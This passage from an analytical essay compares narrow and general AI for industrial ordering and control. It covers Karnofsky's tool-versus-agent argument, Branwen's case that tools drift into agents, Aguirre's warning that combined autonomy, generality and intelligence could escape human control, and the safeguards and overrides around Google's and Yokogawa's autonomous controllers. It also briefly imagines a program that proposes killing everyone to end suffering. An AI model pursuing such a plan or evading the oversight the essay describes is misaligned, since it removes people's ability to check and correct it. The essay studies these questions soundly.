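LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, had already argued publicly against general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing it with universal intelligence, which would mean acting intelligently in every computable environment. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He considers brains general in the sense of a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any calculation. He thinks a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

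Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are equivalent to Turing machines, and think it would hardly matter if they were, because a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Each side uses a standard that is not much help in choosing industrial software. A cheap laptop could also carry out any calculation if it had unlimited memory, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent. Hassabis's claim about learning is stronger, but it still depends on time and data that no waterworks has. The fraction of all possible problems a system could solve is a poor measure too, because most of them are as useless as the random demand records. A more informative measure is how many of people's actual problems a system could learn to solve, and how quickly.

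### Adaptability as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal close to that question, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. They define it as the ability to adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They do not define "useful". A company could do so by estimating profits, but a research field would find it harder.

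A system that could learn any useful task would be about as general as anyone has proposed. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition resembles Chollet's, which is based on how efficiently a system learns, but they object to his calling such a system general and using human performance as the benchmark. LeCun comes even closer to Chollet in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, where he describes intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training.

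Ranking systems by speed can still give a different order from ranking them by efficiency. Suppose one maintenance system has already trained on a thousand factories and needs a day to learn a new type of pump, while another has almost no experience and needs two days. The waterworks should buy the first because it adapts faster, but Chollet might rate the second as more intelligent because he would take the first system's greater experience into account.

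Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that today's language models will get there. They prefer systems with a world model, an internal simulation that a program can use to predict the results of its actions. Language models produce text one piece at a time, and LeCun argues that their mistakes accumulate. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, all n steps are right with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

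If each step has a 1% chance of error, and errors are independent and never corrected, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. An ordering agent that recounts the stock every morning can correct many of the previous day's mistakes, so its reliability need not fall this way as the number of steps grows.

Under this proposal, a company would use the best available specialised systems and have engineers design how they work together, while researchers would try to build a system that can learn almost any specialism quickly. The researchers' aim is hard to distinguish from building general intelligence, so the paper makes a much clearer case for specialised products than for abandoning general research.

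### The case for tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known safety argument in 2012. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

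In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents begin the same way, by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to a person, including the alternatives and likely consequences, while an agent carries out the action. On the first morning of the gasket example, a tool would recommend ordering 88 gaskets, and an agent would send the order to the factory.

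*Tools versus agents* illustrates the benefit with an extreme case. A program asked to prevent human suffering might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A person who saw both would reject the first.

Karnofsky thought that general AI could itself run as a tool, and that this would be far safer than running it as an agent. His argument therefore favours leaving actions to people, whether the model advising them is narrow or general, and is not a case for narrow AI. In his terms, a general model that only gives advice would be a tool, while a specialised system that orders stock by itself would be an agent, even though it would satisfy Goldfeder and colleagues.

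He also considered the objection that a powerful system would have to act to gather data. He answered that a tool could work with the data it has and explain what further data would help. People could then gradually give it more freedom within a particular domain by dropping human review of individual steps once those steps had proved reliable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, classed the proposed system as a kind of oracle, a system that only answers questions, in this case by making plans. Karnofsky had rejected the comparison because he understood the institute's oracles to have goals of their own. According to a comment on his original essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, driving directions are easy to check, but much of the value of a very capable system would lie in large, complicated plans that people carry out without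 fully understanding them. Approving such a plan therefore provides less protection than approving a route in Google Maps.

### Pressure to turn tools into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI tools will become agents, because people want results more than advice. Part of his case rests on Amdahl's law. If one step takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. When a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an instantaneous algorithm can only double the system's speed.

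Stock ordering is less urgent, since waiting an hour for a planner hardly matters when delivery takes four days. The difficulty with having planners check orders is the number of decisions. If they spent 30 seconds a week on each of Alibaba's million or so combinations of product and warehouse, the work would require about 208 full-time staff. At an assumed 100,000 yuan a year each, they would cost 20.8 million yuan, more than the 13.3 million that Alibaba expects to save from its latest policy.

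People may also get worse at checking a system's recommendations. Branwen describes the history of "advanced chess", in which people played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch errors. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games. A planner who approves thousands of good recommendations could similarly lose the habit of questioning them, or start to replace good orders with worse ones.

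Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect. An agent could order extra gaskets for a few weeks to measure the demand that goes unrecorded when the shelf is empty. But Karnofsky's tool could propose the same experiment for a manager to approve, so this advantage matters most when a system needs more experiments than people have time to consider.

Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose only to give advice. He notes that this holds if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof compares only how well the systems do their tasks, but a company may accept slightly worse orders to reduce the chance of a disastrous one.

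A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's essay describes the same progression in ordinary office software. He first writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He adds that he learned to do this safely only after many errors, and that his programs still surprise him.

In low-stakes domains, this progression is close to what Karnofsky recommended, so it's only partly an objection to him. It is a stronger objection to the hope that general AI will remain a tool. Karnofsky replied to a similar point that anyone who released a dangerous agent to gain power would be ignoring common sense about safety, and that the remedy was to stop them with security measures. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them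 will continue.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

A more recent proposal would change the incentives. It comes from *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. Aguirre argues that the greatest danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at mental work, which is close to performance. He thinks only people currently have all three to a high degree, and that a machine with all three could replace people completely and escape their control.

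His examples show how the properties come apart:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | High | High | Low |
| Very capable general system that can't act | Low | High | High |

In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre calls systems with only one of the properties the least problematic. He considers those with two more useful but riskier, and says they need serious effort to manage. He wants governments to prevent the development of systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts, at least until someone can show they are safe. He calls most of the remaining systems "tool AI", using the term more broadly than Karnofsky does because he includes some systems that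 act.

Aguirre proposes using legal liability to counter commercial pressure. A developer whose system combined all three properties would face strict liability, meaning it would have to pay for any harm the system caused even if it had not been careless, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Systems that clearly lack one of the properties, such as self-driving cars, would fall under the ordinary rules. Self-driving cars are autonomous but narrow, and already have their own regulations. A company deciding whether to make its general model more autonomous would then have to weigh the extra revenue against the extra liability.

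He also proposes limiting the computing that goes into any model to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about 50 times his estimate for GPT-4. Specialised systems would rarely come near that limit. By his figures, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4.

Liability would answer Branwen's argument only in countries that adopted it, and only if courts could establish who had to pay. Aguirre also concedes that the three properties are hard to separate. Pushing one very far tends to increase the others, and a highly capable general model may be easy to turn into an agent. Karnofsky's distinction has the same weakness, because if acting is a separate step, programmers who leave it out can add it later.

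A system that lacks one of the properties can still do harm. Branwen mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose very narrow automated trading software went wrong in 2012 and lost money faster than staff could work out the problem. This is consistent with Aguirre's view. He compares tools to chainsaws, which are dangerous but don't have the dangers of a pet tiger, and his proposal is aimed at systems that are dangerous in the way a tiger is.

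### An ordering system that acts without approval

Goldfeder and colleagues would judge Alibaba's ordering system differently, by whether it orders better than the alternatives and how quickly it learns to handle a new product. They do not object to autonomy as such, and a network trained only to order stock is the kind of specialist they recommend.

Karnofsky would call the system an agent because it carries out the action it calculates. But the company had used recommendations and limited trials before giving algorithms final control, which resembles the gradual removal of review that he suggested. He might still ask whether those trials showed that each check the company dropped was unnecessary. They measured average stock and how often products ran out, which provide little evidence about rare and very large mistakes.

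By Aguirre's criteria, the system is autonomous and perhaps highly competent, but narrow, so it would probably not face the strictest liability. He would still want a guarantee about what it can do, stated as a probability of failure with a reason to believe the number. Separate software that caps the size of each order could provide part of that guarantee.

If a confined general model placed the same orders, Goldfeder and colleagues would expect a specialist to do better, although in Baek and colleagues' simulations a general model combined with an ordering formula beat the formula alone. Karnofsky's classification would stay the same, because it depends on who carries out the action. Aguirre's could change completely, because the model would be general and autonomous. If it were also capable enough, only the instructions and permissions around it would keep it out of his most dangerous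 category, and he would accept those only with good evidence that they would hold.

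## Whether autonomy requires generality

Aguirre's proposal assumes that companies can use autonomous systems that aren't general. If they can't, only general systems will ever run a warehouse or factory without someone nearby. Two published scales treat autonomy and generality as separate properties, and narrow systems have run equipment for months or years at a few data centres and chemical plants. The main reason for doubt is that any system left alone for long enough will meet a problem outside its domain.

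### The DeepMind levels

Morris and colleagues give each system a performance level and place it in one of two columns, narrow or general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator | Crowd workers hired online |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None in 2023 |
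| 3, Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4, Exceptional | Top 1% of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None in 2023 |

A general system reaches a level only if it meets the standard on most mental tasks, so it may perform far above that level on some of them. The examples date from September 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

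A separate scale describes how a person and a system divide the work. The last column lists the systems that Morris and colleagues think are likely to make each arrangement succeed.

| Level | Role of the AI | Division of work | Likely to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A person does everything | No AI |
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent narrow AI |
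| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow or emerging general AI |
| 3 | Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Expert narrow or competent general AI |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the work | Expert general AI |
| 5 | Agent | The AI works alone | Exceptional or superhuman general AI |

Morris and colleagues say that better capabilities "unlock" a role but do not determine it. A company can own an expert-level system and still use it only as a tool. Morris and colleagues usually expect a narrow system to need a higher rating than a general one for the same role, because a general system with a low overall rating may be very good at that particular job.

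Taken literally, the table implies that full autonomy requires generality. It lists no narrow system at level 5, and it lists an exceptional narrow system at level 4 only as a possibility. But Morris and colleagues also say that a car able to drive itself everywhere would probably be a narrow system, and such a car would need no driver. The discrepancy may arise because their example of a level 5 agent is a personal assistant, whose work has no fixed boundary. Such work requires generality almost by definition, so the table is much weaker evidence that a job such as ordering gaskets requires it.

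### Degrees instead of two columns

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems from 0 to 5 on four properties. Three of them are simple lists:

| Degree | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | Can do nothing in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task alone | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
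| 2 | Does several tasks, with a person ready to take over at any time | One goal that takes a longer series of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs a person for critical decisions | A goal split into simple subgoals | Several domains that need different mental abilities |
| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances, with a person overseeing the rest | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human mental work |
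| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human mental work |

The fourth property, efficacy, is how much a system can change its surroundings. It depends on the size of the system's effects and on where they occur. Let i be 1 for small effects, 2 for substantial and lasting ones, and 3 for something close to full control. Let e be 1 in a simulation, 2 when the system acts on the world only through people, and 3 when it acts physically. The published scores then follow a simple rule:

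efficacy = i + e − 1

A system that only observes scores 0. A program that makes small adjustments to real valves scores 3, and so does one that makes large changes by persuading people.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the DeepMind scale treats generality as binary, although it comes in degrees and affects how much impact a system is likely to have. This is a weakness for industrial purposes, because the scale classes nearly every specialised system as narrow, from a vibration alarm to software that runs a warehouse. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which allows for degrees, but they don't grade it. They also don't specify what share of tasks a system must master to count as general, saying only that it is probably very high and below 100%.

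The boundaries between degrees on the finer scale are also unclear. The pump wholesaler's software forecasts, buys, reroutes and writes notes. These are related tasks within one line of work, which suggests degree 2, but they involve both calculation and language, which suggests degree 3.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scales to four systems, and the most autonomous one is not the most general. They give Waymo's self-driving car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets a 3 for both when it can use tools. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality, and AlphaGo gets a 3 and a 1. Four chosen examples can't establish a trend, but the car shows that a system can be much more autonomous than it is general. Lassiter and Bent separate the two properties completely, with five dimensions of an agent that include autonomy, learning and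 goal-directed behaviour but not generality.

### Four industrial profiles

The same scales give roughly these ratings for four systems that a factory or wholesaler might use:

| System | DeepMind column and role | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration alarm | Narrow, tool | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordering system that releases its own orders | Narrow, agent within ordering | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
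| General chatbot that only advises | General, consultant | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 or more |
| General model that runs purchasing | General, agent within purchasing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 or more |

The alarm does one task, comparing a reading with a limit, and a technician decides everything that follows. It can look autonomous because it runs day and night with nobody watching, but it pursues no goal, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wouldn't call it an agent.

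The ordering system chooses quantities and sends them to the factory, and a person steps in only when something unusual happens. The system is just as narrow as the alarm. The difference in autonomy comes from what the company lets it do with its output.

The chatbot can discuss bearings, draft a contract and compare suppliers, but it can't place an order. AVA, a language-model assistant for process plants, is close to this profile. Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026), based on a company release, reports that refinery planners can ask AVA to create plans, evaluate disruptions and help with decisions about buying crude oil. AVA coordinates tasks under a user's direction.

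If a manager gives the chatbot access to the stock records, the suppliers' email addresses and a budget, it becomes the purchasing system in the last row. Its autonomy rises from 2 to 4, but the model and its generality stay the same. If the manager instead required a planner to approve every order from the specialised system, that system's autonomy would fall and its generality would remain at 1. Autonomy therefore depends largely on what the operator allows a system to do, which does not change how general the system is.

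Autonomy is largely a matter of permission, but it also requires ability. A company could let a coin toss decide its orders, but someone would have to intervene when stock ran out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity to act without outside direction, which requires both permission and the ability to cope. It is harder to determine how long a narrow system can cope before someone has to step in.

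### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to use them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. But staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work and asked whether the system could do it for them.

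*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the autonomous version. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software picks the combination that should use the least energy while staying within safety limits. The local control system checks the chosen actions and carries them out. A person approving each set of actions would have to make 288 decisions a day.

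Cooling efficiency was at first 12% better than before the AI took control, and about 30% better after nine months. These are the company's own figures, and other changes at the sites may explain part of the gain. The saving was smaller than the one reported for the earlier system, although the two figures may use different baselines. Gamble and Gao say they kept the system to a narrower range of settings for safety, even though this meant saving less energy.

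They also added eight safety mechanisms around the networks. The software estimates its own uncertainty and discards actions in which it has little confidence. It checks the rest against limits set by the operators, and the local system then checks them against its own limits. The cloud software stays in constant contact with the building, and the system is continuously monitored for violations. If one occurs, control switches automatically to a neutral state, gradually, so that the equipment doesn't change suddenly. Conventional rules can take over from the AI, and staff can override it at any time.

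None of these mechanisms requires knowledge of anything beyond cooling. The networks couldn't do related tasks such as ordering a spare fan, but they learned to use winter weather to make colder water, which surprised an experienced operator.

### Running a distillation column

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, reports a test in a setting where mistakes are more dangerous. The chemical company JSR had a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The column produced butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid had to stay at the right level while the plant used as much waste heat as possible in place of steam, and rain or snow could quickly upset the balance. The existing automatic controllers couldn't manage this, so experienced operators adjusted two valves by hand.

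The replacement was a reinforcement-learning algorithm called FKDPP, which Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the algorithm in it. They then checked the resulting controller against past records, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and against live data. At this stage, operators typed the controller's suggested valve settings into the plant's system themselves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The next step was to let the specialised model move the valves directly.

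It did so for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies say the job needed only monitoring and basically no human intervention, and all the butadiene met the required standard. The plant's staff remember the run as more tense. The AI was using the valves in ways they had never thought of, so several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could switch it off, and were evidently told no.

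After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for most of a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40 degrees Celsius. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems and 40% less steam use than under manual control. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over JSR's synthetic rubber business, then adopted the controller permanently. Yokogawa also says the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, but the staff later described a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. The good results may therefore have come from more than one version of the model.

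Most of the protection did not depend on the AI. Interlocks prevent equipment from starting unless certain conditions hold, and the emergency shutdown and fire protection systems worked as before. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, and staff could return the column to normal control. That may be why one employee said he'd had no worries about the test. Another put the controller's reliability at 100%, but no published failure data supports that figure.

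Later installations have been larger. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated FKDPP agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control a unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. The companies introduced them in three phases. In initial results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that engineers first used a simulator to test how the agents behaved near the unit's limits, and left the existing interlocks in place. Operators still intervene by hand, though much less often than before.

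Learned control has since become an ordinary product. Yokogawa's CENTUM R7.02 control system, which went on sale on 19 November 2026, includes AI functions as standard and supports control by AI, according to the company's Japanese press release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

All of this evidence comes from the companies that built or bought the systems, and the savings could easily be smaller than they report. But the exact savings hardly matter to whether autonomy requires generality. A controller that handles only two valves ran them for long periods while people watched, and the plant's owner liked the result enough to keep the controller.

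### The argument from exceptions

A distillation column is a more predictable environment than a warehouse. Weather and raw materials vary, but sensors measure the effects, and the controller can train on similar variations in a simulator. Yokogawa claims only that its controllers can handle new situations "to a certain extent". A purchasing system has to deal with customers, dockworkers and governments, any of which can cause problems that do not appear in its data.

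If dockworkers announce a strike that will begin in two weeks, a buyer who hears the news can order more gaskets now from a factory that uses another port. The ordering system will keep using a four-day lead time until deliveries are late. Even if it has learned to respond to late deliveries, it will lack the information that the union settled the last strike in three days and that every competitor is about to book the same air freight.

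A mislabelled part is a smaller problem but may be harder to notice. If a factory puts 100 shaft seals in a box marked as gaskets, the software counts 100 gaskets that don't exist and orders too few, and nothing in its records looks wrong. A warehouse worker who opened the box would see the mistake and know that a customer who needs a gasket can't use a seal.

Neither problem is likely in any given week, so a successful trial says little about them. If exceptions happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the probability of seeing none in t years is

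P = e^(−rt)

If a system averages three exceptions a year, there is still a 5% chance of a year without any. A year without exceptions therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly three a year with 95% confidence. For a 35-day run without exceptions, the limit at the same confidence is about 31 a year.

Morris and colleagues give a related reason to think that autonomy needs some generality. They suggest that a system may work well as a collaborator, expert or agent only if it has certain metacognitive abilities (abilities that concern its own thinking), which they treat as part of general intelligence. One such ability is knowing when to ask for help. They assume that even a fully autonomous agent would consult people at the right moments.

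A narrow system can have part of this ability, however. Google's cooling software discards actions in which it has low confidence, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that Waymo's cars may request human help in unusual situations. A program can detect that deliveries are unusually late without understanding the strike that delayed them. But it can't detect a problem this way if its data still look normal, as with the box of seals. The chemical plant also had a safe response that needed no understanding, since staff could return to normal control or shut the process down, whereas a warehouse that stops ordering will run out of stock.

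A confined general model has a better chance of handling the strike, because it can use the text of the announcement and some general information about strikes. Baek and colleagues' simulations with late and lost shipments give this some support, though a lost delivery is a fairly simple exception.

A company can also leave the exceptions to its staff, who supply the outside knowledge so that the system can remain narrow. This is close to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's degree 4. They don't consider degree 5 desirable, except for a system with tight limits and reliably aligned behaviour. The argument from exceptions is therefore much stronger against removing people altogether than against letting a narrow system do most of the work.

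The staff time this takes depends on the number of exceptions. Suppose the wholesaler's software makes 2,000 decisions a week and refers 1% of them to staff, who spend 20 minutes on each. That takes less than seven hours a week. If the company then lets the software choose suppliers and reroute shipments, and the share rises to 5%, the work takes 33 hours, nearly a full-time job. At some point, greater autonomy would save no labour unless the system could handle more of the exceptions itself.

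### Counting the exceptions

Companies could settle much of this dispute by keeping a log. For each exception, they would record whether the system handled it, handed it to a person or missed it, and what information eventually solved the problem. Two fractions would then be enough:

share handed back = exceptions handed to people / all exceptions

share needing outside knowledge = handed-back exceptions that needed it / all handed-back exceptions

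The total has to include missed exceptions, and the company should report them separately, because otherwise a system that never referred a problem to a person would look like the best one. Someone other than the vendor should decide what counts as outside knowledge. If a planner solved a late delivery by looking up another warehouse's stock, the system needed only better data from within the domain, but if she relied on knowing how long customs strikes usually last, she used outside knowledge.

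The important comparison is across levels of autonomy. A company might begin with a system that recommends orders, then let it place small ones, then all of them, and finally let it choose suppliers. If specialised systems hand a smaller share of exceptions back to people at each step, without missing more of them, autonomy doesn't require much generality in that line of work. If the share stops falling and most of the remaining cases need outside knowledge, those who think autonomy requires generality have a good case. Their case would be stronger if a confined general model with the same permissions handled those cases correctly.

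The published accounts of the Google and Yokogawa systems report energy savings but not these counts. The closest they come is the "significant decrease" in manual intervention at Fadhili, but the companies haven't said how many interventions remain or what knowledge the operators had that the agents lacked.

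## Whether competence carries over to new machines, products and tasks

A controller that has run one distillation column for a year has shown that it can run that column. The plant's owner may also want to know whether it could handle a different raw material, run another column or plan maintenance. A system can handle one of these changes and fail at the others.

The maintenance system at the waterworks could face new conditions on the same pumps, such as colder water or a heavier load, move to new machines, such as electric motors, or take on a different kind of task, such as ordering spare bearings. Engineers call it a distribution shift when conditions change and new data no longer resemble the data used to build a system. The tests below mostly use language models, because a specialised model can't attempt an unrelated task.

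### New conditions for the same product

Baek and colleagues compared an operations research (OR) rule with a language model on InventoryBench, their set of 1,320 simulated ordering problems. Demand is invented in 720 of the problems and comes from the sales records of the clothing retailer H&M in the other 600. Each problem starts with no stock and only five past demand figures. Depending on the problem, orders arrive at once, after four periods, or unpredictably, with an equal chance of arriving after one, two or three periods or never.

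The score compares the profit with what a seller would earn by meeting all demand without ever having stock left over:

score = total profit / (p × total demand)

Here p is the profit on a unit, and an overall loss counts as zero. Suppose customers want 500 gaskets at a profit of $4 each, so the maximum is $2,000. A system that sells 480 of them and pays $200 to hold stock earns $1,720 and scores 0.86.

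The results for Gemini 3 Flash, published in 2026, depend heavily on the conditions:

| Cases | OR rule alone | Model alone | Model supplies the rule's inputs | Model can override the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,320 | 0.445 | 0.494 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| Late and lost orders | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.218 | 0.385 |
| Steady demand | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.780 | 0.771 |
| Demand trending upward | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.791 | 0.761 |
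| Demand that drops suddenly | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.656 | 0.611 |
| Several sudden changes | 0.700 | 0.628 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| H&M products | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.537 | 0.525 |

The rows below "Late and lost orders" leave out the cases with unpredictable deliveries.

The model's lead over the rule comes entirely from the cases with late and lost orders, where the rule keeps counting missing shipments and the model can reorder them. In the other 880 cases, the published averages work out at about 0.59 for the rule alone and 0.57 for the model alone. Few real suppliers lose a quarter of their shipments, so a wholesaler with reliable suppliers might do better with the rule alone than with the model alone.

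The model's other advantage is that it detects lasting changes in demand, which the rule's average of past sales is slow to reflect. But it also detects false changes. When demand was steady apart from random variation, the model alone scored 0.653 and the rule 0.802.

The rule also has an advantage when lead times are long. With a four-period delay, several shipments are on the way at once. The rule subtracts them all correctly, but the model can miss some. This helps explain why, when deliveries were predictable, the model did better if the rule set the quantity.

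Baek and colleagues compared the general model with a deliberately simple rule that nobody had adapted to the new conditions. An engineer could adapt it by adding a test for shifts in demand and a time limit after which the software treats an order as lost. The comparison therefore suggests that the model can save some of the work of foreseeing each change, but not that it would beat a rule designed for those changes. The simulation also reveals the true demand when the shelf is empty, which a real shop would have to estimate.

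### When the details of a familiar fault change

Maintenance offers a stricter test of whether a model responds to conditions or recognises familiar patterns. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,690 multiple-choice questions based on 118 rules that engineers wrote for 16 types of building and industrial equipment. A rule might raise an alert when a temperature stays above 80°F for two hours. Each question describes the machine and the alert, and the model chooses what the technician should check.

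Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the 29 models, averaging 73.6% across equipment types, followed by GPT-5.4 with 73.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 72.7%. Nine practitioners averaged 45%, so the questions call for specialist knowledge. When De Silva and colleagues increased the number of options from four to ten, Opus 4.6's score fell to 59.8%. A program that picked the option most similar in wording to the question scored 38.9% on the ten-option version, a higher score than 14 of the 29 language models achieved.

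The researchers then reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added "None of the above" as an option. The original answer should then have been wrong, but Opus 4.6 still chose it 63% of the time, and none of the eight models tested chose "None of the above" on more than 24% of questions.

This is good evidence that the models partly match a type of rule to a type of repair, but it may exaggerate the problem. A stuck valve can make a room too hot or too cold, so checking the valve could be sensible advice in both cases. Although De Silva and colleagues checked the reversed questions by hand, a technician might still disagree with some of their answers.

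Small differences between the leading models mean little, because many questions come from the same rule. A model that recognises a rule tends to get most of its questions right. If each rule produces m questions and r is the correlation between the results within a rule, n questions provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. De Silva and colleagues report 5,180 questions of the main type, about 44 per rule, with an average correlation of 0.896. The formula gives about 131, so the test covers far fewer distinct situations than its size implies.

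Wording also affects scores. Rewriting the rules as ordinary prose lowered them by an average of 4.2 points across 17 models. Li and colleagues found a larger effect in the battery section of PHMForge, their 2026 test of maintenance agents. With access to battery-analysis tools, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 91.7% of attempts when the question used a battery's exact code, such as "B0005", and in 80.6% when it said "Battery 5". A company could remove much of that difficulty by giving the agent a list of the names its staff use.

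### New machines

An agent's performance can vary widely between machines, which its average score doesn't show. In Patel and colleagues' AssetOpsBench, the 141 main tasks concern a data centre's cooling equipment. GPT-4.1 did best, completing 65% of them when it chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. When models had to write the whole plan first, none completed more than 46%, and GPT-4.1 completed 38%.

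All seven models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. Even then, the surrounding software mattered about as much as the choice of model. Letting the assistants ask the coordinating agent for clarification raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 59% to 66%, slightly above GPT-4.1's.

Patel and colleagues also tried their system on other equipment, apparently with Llama 4 Maverick. It solved almost all of 42 tasks based on a data set from a live deployment, but only four of 15 (26.7%) about compressors on metro trains. A result of four out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 52%, but the gap between the two scores is still too large to be explained by chance. Familiarity may explain part of it, since the data for the 42 tasks came from the researchers' own company, IBM. The system's score for the data centre would not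 have predicted either result.

PHMForge tests newer models on a wider range of machines. Its 99 tasks cover eight classes of equipment, including jet engines, bearings, motors and batteries. An agent must choose among 39 tools. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.6%. Most failures came from using the right tools in the wrong order.

Li and colleagues report that an agent completed 84.1% of tasks on familiar equipment but only 42.7% when it moved from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors without further preparation. Some loss is to be expected, because a motor fault may appear in the electric current as well as the vibration, and the categories of fault differ.

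Part of the 41-point gap probably exists because motor faults are harder to identify. In the main test, Opus 4.6 identified 87% of bearing faults correctly but only 71% of motor faults. To isolate the effect of changing machines, researchers would have to compare the unprepared agent with one prepared for motors, on the same motor tasks. Without that comparison, the gap is best read as an upper estimate of how much the change reduced the agent's performance.

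### Training on one machine and testing on others

De Silva and colleagues trained three small language models further on questions about air-handling units, and tested them before and after on questions about all the other equipment. One training method used written explanations of the answers, and the other used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

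| Model | Further training | Air handlers | Other equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 50.9 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | Explanations | 52.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | Rewards | 53.0 | 61.8 |
| Granite 3.3 | None | 59.0 | 56.6 |
| Granite 3.3 | Explanations | 58.8 | 59.6 |
| Granite 3.3 | Rewards | 54.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 | None | 56.5 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3 | Explanations | 68.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3 | Rewards | 55.3 | 64.8 |

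In five of the six cases, training on air handlers improved scores on other equipment, and by more than on the air handlers themselves. If the models had mainly learned facts about air handlers, their scores should have improved more on air handlers. They probably learned how to approach this type of question, such as how to relate a list of sensor conditions to a list of repairs.

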